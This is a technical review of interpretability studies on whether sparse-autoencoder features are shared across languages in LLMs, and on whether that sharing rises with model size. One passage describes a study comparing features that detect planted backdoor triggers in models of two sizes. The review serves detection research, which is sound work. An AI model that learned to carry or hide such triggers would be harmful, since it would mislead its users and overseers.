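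The researchers measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each token before and after the patch. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it is about 0.23. They divided the average divergence by the number of shared features, and treated a lower value as a sign that the features are more interchangeable.

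Dividing divergence by the number of shared features can suggest an improvement even when total divergence has not fallen. In Qwen3-1.7B, total divergence rose slightly, from 0.62 at layer 16 to 0.68 at layer 26, but divergence per feature fell from 0.042 to 0.0085 because the number of shared features rose from about 15 to 80. The share of patches that changed the model's most likely next token also rose, from 24 to 36 percent.

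Gemma had the highest overlap of the five models, and swapping the shared values changed its most likely next token in 32 percent of cases, averaged over its 16 layers. The figure for Llama was 14 percent, but a typical patch changed only about seven features in Llama, compared with more than 110 in Gemma.

The study does not measure how much two solutions in the same language would disrupt each other. The same-language comparison replays a single solution, so the patch changes nothing and the divergence is zero by design. Two separately written English solutions would also have different feature strengths, and only disruption beyond what those differences cause could be due to language. Bogdanov and Huang acknowledge that they sampled only one solution per problem and language.

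### Controls with other problems and random values

Bogdanov and Huang ran two controls on seven layers, including at least one from each model. One control took the values from a different problem in the donor language. The other kept the values from the same problem but shuffled them among the shared features. If the shared features carry information about the particular problem, both controls should disrupt the output more than the ordinary patch does.

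The control was more disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons. Half of the 28 comparisons used a dictionary trained to make languages agree. With the ordinary SAEs, the shuffled-values control was more disruptive in all seven layers, and the different-problem control was more disruptive in five.

One of the two exceptions was Gemma. At layer 21, the divergence per feature was 0.0088 with values from the same problem and 0.0081 with values from a different one, while shuffled values gave 0.0645. Each shared feature seems to have a typical strength that the model depends on but that carries almost no information about the problem being solved. Bogdanov and Huang call the exceptions explainable edge cases and attribute this one to Gemma sharing about 90 percent of its features regardless of the problem. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that Gemma's shared fraction, the highest in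 the study, is poor evidence of shared reasoning.

The shared fraction may be partly an artefact. The researchers trained the SAEs on normalized activations, from which they had subtracted each coordinate's average, but they passed raw activations through the SAEs for patching and defined the shared fraction by the features found in that step. The raw activations still contain the average, which is the same for every text. If it is large, it could push the same features into the top 128 every time.

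Bogdanov and Huang repeated the patching with normalized activations on a few layers. In the two Qwen layers, the ordinary SAE's divergence per feature was six to nine times higher than in the original patching. The check produced no usable result for Gemma, so it is unknown whether its 87 to 96 percent would hold with normalized activations.

### A dictionary trained to make languages agree

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second dictionary at every layer, which they call a geometry-invariant SAE (GI-SAE). It has the same structure as the ordinary one, but its training objective has an extra term:

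$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the reconstruction error, $N$ is the number of activations in a training batch, $s_{ij}$ is the scaled cosine similarity between the features of activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem, in any language and at any token. The extra term is small when activations from one problem have similar features and activations from different problems do not.

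The GI-SAE raised the CKA between the two languages' feature activations at nearly all of the 78 layers tested, but it made the features more interchangeable, as measured by the divergence per feature, at only 39 of those layers.

| Model | Shared fraction with the GI-SAE | Rise in CKA | Layers where features became more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
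| Qwen3-4B | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest rise in CKA, but its features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, the GI-SAE made the swaps more disruptive at every layer.

Bogdanov and Huang grouped the layers by their shared fraction under the ordinary SAE. The GI-SAE made features more interchangeable in 49 percent of the layers with low sharing, 83 percent of those with moderate sharing (15 to 60 percent), and 6 percent of those with very high sharing. They conclude that the shared fraction under the ordinary SAE is a useful guide to whether GI-SAE training will help.

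The pattern may be due more to the particular models than to their levels of sharing. All 20 successes in the moderate group are Qwen layers, and the four failures are Phi layers. In the group with very high sharing, all 16 Gemma layers failed and the only other layer, from Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded. Qwen succeeded at every level of sharing, so the data can't separate the effect of moderate sharing from the effects of Qwen's other properties.

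The GI-SAE also reconstructs activations less accurately, typically with 1.5 to 2 times the error of the ordinary SAE. Patching does not change the unreconstructed part, so a dictionary that captures less may cause less disruption because there is less to swap. At layers 16 and 19 of Qwen3-1.7B, where the error was 3.2 and 4.2 times as high, the divergence per feature fell by more than 90 percent, compared with 37 and 48 percent at layers 17 and 18. Some of the apparent gain in interchangeability probably comes from poorer reconstruction.

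### Overlap, geometry and function

High feature overlap, high geometric similarity and equal function are separate findings, and none guarantees another. Gemma's features overlapped almost completely, but swapping their values often changed the output. Llama's CKA rose sharply under the GI-SAE, but interchangeability did not consistently improve.

A network's function can also stay nearly the same while the geometry of its activations changes. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Its accuracy was 85.9 percent before the change, 85.5 percent when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 percent when they made them as different as possible.

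Zhou and colleagues found that an activation from one model can work in another even when the two models have no features in common. They took the activation for a country's name from an English-only model, rotated it, and inserted it into a German-only model that was completing a sentence about another country's capital. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85 percent of cases. A random vector did so about half the time, and an activation from the German model itself did so 98 percent of the time. For four other languages, the rotated activation had this effect in at least 66 percent of cases.

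These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each language. They describe the result as flipping the prediction, but they count any increase in the probability of the inserted answer as a success, even if the model would still have given a different answer.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model measured only the overlap of features across languages. The "opposite of small" experiments tested function, but only in Haiku and on one simple task, so they can't show whether features that fire in several languages are more interchangeable in Haiku than in the smaller model.

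## Does the shared fraction rise with model size?

A comparison of two models can't establish a trend. If sharing varied from model to model for reasons unrelated to size, the larger of two models would still have the higher shared fraction half the time. Sharing would rise with size across three models by chance one time in six, and across five models one time in 120. Anthropic's claim that shared circuitry grows with model scale therefore needs support from other comparisons.

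Four of the studies described so far measured feature sharing in models of more than one size. A fifth, *LLM Forensics* (2026), studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model to change its behaviour. It compares the features that detect a French trigger with those that detect a German one, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Kept the same | Changed along with size | Result for larger models |
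|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Paragraphs, overlap formula | Finetuning, probably dictionary width and L0 | Higher overlap |
| Karne | Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters | Sentences, dictionary width, low L0 | Depth | Same pattern, no rise claimed |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Active features per token | Problems included, dictionary width and training data | About the same |
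| Harrasse and colleagues | 4-layer and 12-layer models, Llama 3.2 1B | Languages in the dictionary's training text | Model's training text, depth | Peak in the middle layers appears |
| *LLM Forensics* | 1 and 8 billion parameters | Cut-off for detecting a trigger | Number of layers compared | More shared trigger features |

### Three sizes of Gemma

Karne controlled the method most tightly, using the same sentences, dictionary width and low L0 for each size of Gemma 3. In all three models, changing a sentence's script removed fewer features than changing its language, and the feature overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases was well above the baseline. The curves for the smallest model were noisier. Karne concluded that the pattern held across model sizes, but did not claim that sharing rose with size.

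Karne plotted the three models together but did not report averages for the two smaller ones, so a modest rise is possible, though a doubling is unlikely. A model that shared half as much as the largest one would have an average overlap of about 0.20 between English and Russian, against a baseline of 0.13, which hardly fits Karne's statement that the overlap is well above the baseline at every size. Using the same dictionary width for every model should also make the larger ones look more multilingual than they are, so the lack of an obvious rise is stronger evidence against a real one. Karne has released his sentences and code, so anyone with the models could compute the missing averages.

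The results for Serbian differ. Topic features in the later layers failed to activate on Serbian text much less often in the larger models than in the smaller ones, while their miss rate on English paraphrases changed little.

### Two sizes of Qwen

Bogdanov and Huang found that the shared fraction rose with depth from 11 to 62 percent in Qwen3-1.7B and from 13 to 51 percent in Qwen3-4B. The models have 28 and 36 layers, respectively, so the table below compares them at the same relative depth.

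| Relative depth | Shared fraction, Qwen3-1.7B | Shared fraction, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| 75% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| 86% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| 89% | 40.2% | 40.0% |
| 96–97% | 62.4% | 51.4% |

The larger model's shared fraction is a few points higher at most depths and 11 points lower near the output. Its biggest advantage in the table is a factor of 1.4, at 75 percent depth. Each model's figures come from the problems it solved in all six languages, and the larger model solved more of them, so even a six-point gap may not be due to size.

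Bogdanov and Huang also report a peak CKA of 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger. The smaller model's score came from fewer problems, which tends to raise CKA, so sample size probably doesn't explain why it is lower. This is only weak evidence that the shared fraction rises with model size, because a higher CKA doesn't mean that more features are shared.

Both Qwen models are small, and the larger has only about 2.4 times as many parameters as the smaller, while Karne's Gemma models span a factor of 27. Bogdanov and Huang describe the Qwen pair as only a "within-generation scale check".

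### The 4-layer model and the trigger features

Harrasse and colleagues scored how evenly features fire across languages at each layer. In their 12-layer models, which have about 178 million parameters, the score peaks in the middle layers. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar peak. In a 4-layer model with about 69 million parameters, however, every layer scores about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the peak appears only above a minimum model size.

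The training text is an equally good explanation. Harrasse and colleagues trained the 4-layer models on TinyStories, simple stories that they translated into five languages, and the 12-layer models on web text. A model may not need many abstract features to predict simple stories. Depth matters too, because if the first and last layers of a 4-layer model handle the words of particular languages, only two layers are left in between. Training a 4-layer model on the web text would separate the effect of the text from that of depth. This experiment would take few resources, since Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, dictionaries and code.

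*LLM Forensics* reports the sharpest contrast between two model sizes. It measures how well each SAE feature detects a trigger using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the feature rarely misses the trigger and rarely fires without it. A feature counts as shared if it scores at least 0.8 for both the French and the German trigger. The smaller model had no shared features in the 10 layers where the comparison was possible, while the larger model had some in 13 of 27 layers, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.37.

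Under a fixed cut-off, a small difference in scores can decide whether a feature counts as shared. A feature that scores 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.78 for the German one counts as unshared, while one that scores 0.86 and 0.81 counts as shared. If the smaller model detects triggers a little less reliably, its overlap could fall to zero even if it organizes languages the same way as the larger model. Trigger detectors are also a very narrow group of features, so the result is weak evidence about how the two models represent ordinary text.

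### The spread between model families

Models of similar size can differ far more than the two Qwen models do. Bogdanov and Huang measured shared fractions from about 1 to 96 percent across five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. But much of that range comes from comparing different depths. They tested Phi-3-mini only in its first two thirds, where the Qwen models also have low shared fractions. The next table uses one layer from each model, about two thirds of the way through.

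| Model | Parameters | Layer | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 18 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 18 | 15.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 20 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 23 | 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 22 | 92.1% |

At this depth, Phi shares almost the same fraction of features as either Qwen model, although Bogdanov and Huang place it in a different group. Llama and Gemma still differ by a factor of 17, although Gemma shares about as many features between different problems as Llama does. Model families differ even when Gemma is excluded, since Qwen3-4B shares three times as much as Llama but only 1.1 times as much as the smaller Qwen.

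The five models differ in their mixture of training text and in their dictionaries, and nobody has worked out which of these produces the spread. Haiku and the 18-layer model come from the same developer, but they may also differ in more than size. If their training text or dictionaries differed, that could have produced a gap as large as the one Anthropic reported.

### More training also increases sharing

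Sharing can rise while the number of parameters stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features through pretraining with crosscoders, in this case sparse dictionaries trained jointly on activations from different checkpoints of one model. In multilingual models, features that detected specific tokens gave way to features that work across languages. Because one dictionary covers all the checkpoints, a difference in dictionary width can't explain the change.

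The pattern is similar for neurons. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) picked the 500 neurons that respond most selectively to a concept in each language, and found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them (about 83 neurons, or a Jaccard overlap of 0.09). The overlap changed in step with the correlation and the mutual information between the languages' neurons. The paper calls the overlap substantial given that the model has over 200 million MLP parameters, but the number of neurons is the more relevant comparison, since each neuron has many parameters. With 100,000 neurons, for example, two random lists of 500 would share two or three, so 83 would still be far above chance.

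In Zhou and colleagues' single-language models, the CKA between translated sentences rose steadily as each model's training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, with all three pooling rules they used. The amount of training text in each language therefore seems to affect how similarly models represent content across languages. Larger models usually train on more text, so a comparison of finished models mixes the effects of model size and training text.

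### What else differs between a small and a large model

Competence in the weaker language is probably the most important difference. A larger model could share more features between English and Serbian just because it has learned more Serbian. That increase would matter to someone who wants to know whether Haiku handles Chinese better, but it wouldn't show that size itself makes a model's representations more universal.

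The amount of training text in each language can also vary with model size. A developer may give a small model less text in the rarer languages, and that model will then share a smaller fraction of its features across languages, regardless of its parameter count. Differences in tokenizer and depth also affect the measurement, but models from one family usually have the same tokenizer, and plotting each layer separately helps account for depth.

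Finetuning is a particular problem for Anthropic's comparison, since Haiku was finetuned and the 18-layer model wasn't. Harrasse and colleagues found that some failures outside English came from weakly active features, and that finetuning strengthened those features and the connections between them. Stronger features in French or Chinese would be more likely to pass their thresholds and count as shared. Finetuning also improved the language-specific processing near the output, which could lower the overlap there. The dictionary's training data matters too. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data had very few features for refusing requests. Haiku's dictionary was trained partly on finetuning data, so it probably contains kinds of features that the smaller model's dictionary lacks.

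### Which artifacts could explain Anthropic's result

The table lists the parts of the method that could create a gap between two models or hide one. "Exaggerates" means the larger model appears to share more than it does.

| Suspected artifact | Effect on a comparison between sizes | Evidence | Ruled out for Anthropic's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | Equal widths exaggerate a rise. Widths that grow faster than the model's content hide it | Karne: overlap fell when the dictionary grew 16-fold | No. Haiku's largest dictionary is three times as wide, but nobody knows how much more Haiku represents |
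| Feature splitting | Lowers the overlap of whichever model has the finer features | Ameisen and colleagues: features in Haiku seemed less general in larger dictionaries | No |
| Threshold and L0 | A higher L0 in the larger model exaggerates a rise in raw overlap | Ameisen and colleagues: L0 of 235 for Haiku and 88 for the 18-layer model, in the largest dictionaries | Partly, because each model has its own baseline |
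| Pooling | "Active anywhere" can exaggerate a rise if the larger model gains more from longer texts | Jermyn and Gurnee: overlap rose with text length | No. The researchers report only one rule |
| Texts | Names and dates shrink the ratio between models. Free translation may hide a rise | Karne's earlier study: lower overlap between paraphrases in the largest Gemma than in the smallest | Mostly, if both models read the same paragraphs |
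| Baseline | A higher chance overlap in the larger model exaggerates a rise | Karne: nearly identical baselines in three sizes of Gemma | Partly. The baselines are plotted but not printed |

Several of these effects push in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel. Their size is harder to determine. Suppose Haiku's overlap is 0.20 and the smaller model's is 0.10. The ratio of shared to unshared features is then 0.25 in Haiku and 0.11 in the smaller model, so an artifact would have to change this ratio by a factor of 2.25 to produce the whole gap.

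In Karne's results, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averages 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio of shared to unshared features therefore differs by a factor of 2.9, which is comparable to the doubling Anthropic reported. Model size may not explain this difference, because the model family, the tokenizer and the SAEs differ as well. Anthropic's two models are probably more alike, and its researchers used the same type of dictionary for both, so its doubling seems less likely to be purely an artifact, though the published numbers don't rule that out.

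### An experiment that would separate size from method

A good test would use at least four sizes of model from one family, all trained on the same mixture of languages with the same tokenizer, and none finetuned. With four models, the shared fraction would rise in order of size by chance only one time in 24. Testing more languages or texts would not lower that chance, because the claim is about models.

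Researchers would then train SAEs on each of the four models with three widths and three values of L0, which makes 36 dictionaries for each depth tested. Two more random seeds at the middle setting would add eight. They should compare the models once at equal L0 and once at equal reconstruction error. If the larger models share more in both comparisons, neither way of matching them can be the cause.

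The compute needed depends on the models and the type of dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang trained 156 small SAEs and ran all their other tests in about 60 hours on a single graphics card, though they used fairly little text. Cross-layer transcoders for models the size of Haiku would take much more compute.

The texts should be human translations, with paraphrases that native speakers have checked. Karne's 300 sentences meet this standard in English, Russian and Serbian, but the test also needs a language such as Chinese and some longer texts. For every layer and language pair, the researchers would report the shared fraction, a floor measured between unrelated texts on the same topic, and a ceiling measured between paraphrases in one language.

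To separate the effect of size from that of competence, researchers could compare models with the same prediction error on, for example, Serbian text. They would take a small model at the end of training and a larger model from the same family at the checkpoint where it first reaches the small model's error. If the larger model still shares more features between English and Serbian, size has an effect beyond competence. If the gap disappears, the larger model shares more at the end of training because it has learned Serbian better. This comparison requires training checkpoints, which many developers don't release.

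The last part is a check that doesn't use a dictionary, such as CKA between translations minus CKA between shuffled sentences. It wouldn't measure how many features are shared, but if it rose with model size along with the shared fraction, the rise would be unlikely to come from the SAEs. Swapping activations between languages, and comparing the disruption with that from swapping between two solutions in the same language, would show whether the shared features also have the same function.

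### Could one dictionary serve several sizes?

SharedSAE, a single dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained for several models, removes the need to match widths and seeds. If such a dictionary covered a small and a large model from one family, researchers could run each model alone on an English text and its Chinese translation and compute the overlap with the same list of features. They could also compare the models feature by feature. If a feature for floods fired on English text in both models but on Chinese text only in the larger one, that would be direct evidence that the larger model generalizes further. Researchers can't make this comparison with separate dictionaries, because feature 12 in one is unrelated to feature 12 in the other.

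When features were chosen separately for each model, the dictionary explained between 79 and 82 percent of the variance in all four models, so reconstruction error was nearly matched without tuning. Three dictionaries trained from different seeds differed by at most 0.003 in the fraction of variance explained, but this doesn't show that they learned the same features, which matters more for measuring overlap.

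The method could also help measure the effect of finetuning. Ognev and colleagues attached the finetuned version of Llama 3.2 1B to a dictionary trained on four models, including the original version, and the dictionary explained slightly more variance than a dedicated SAE did. Comparing the overlap between languages in the original and finetuned models, using the same dictionary, would show how much of a gap like Anthropic's could come from finetuning.

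The current dictionary isn't suitable for a test of size, though. Ognev and colleagues trained it only on English text, so it probably has few features for the grammar or vocabulary of other languages, and leaving those out would inflate the overlap. One feature did respond to the same evaluative concept in two languages. None of the models in the study has more than about 2 billion parameters. Ognev and colleagues also read activations at about 85 percent of each model's depth, where processing is usually becoming language-specific again. They report that the middle layers gave different results for how well one model's features rebuild another's activations.

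The training objective could also hide a real difference between sizes. Each model's features have to rebuild the other models' activations as well as its own, which encourages the encoders to respond alike. If a large model represented floods the same way in English and Chinese and a small model did not, training would push their encoders toward choosing similar features anyway. The encoders still differ, since all four models agreed on an average of only 59 of the 128 features that each chose for a token. Researchers could measure the effect by training a second dictionary in which each model's features rebuild only its own activations, then checking whether the shared fraction differs more between sizes.
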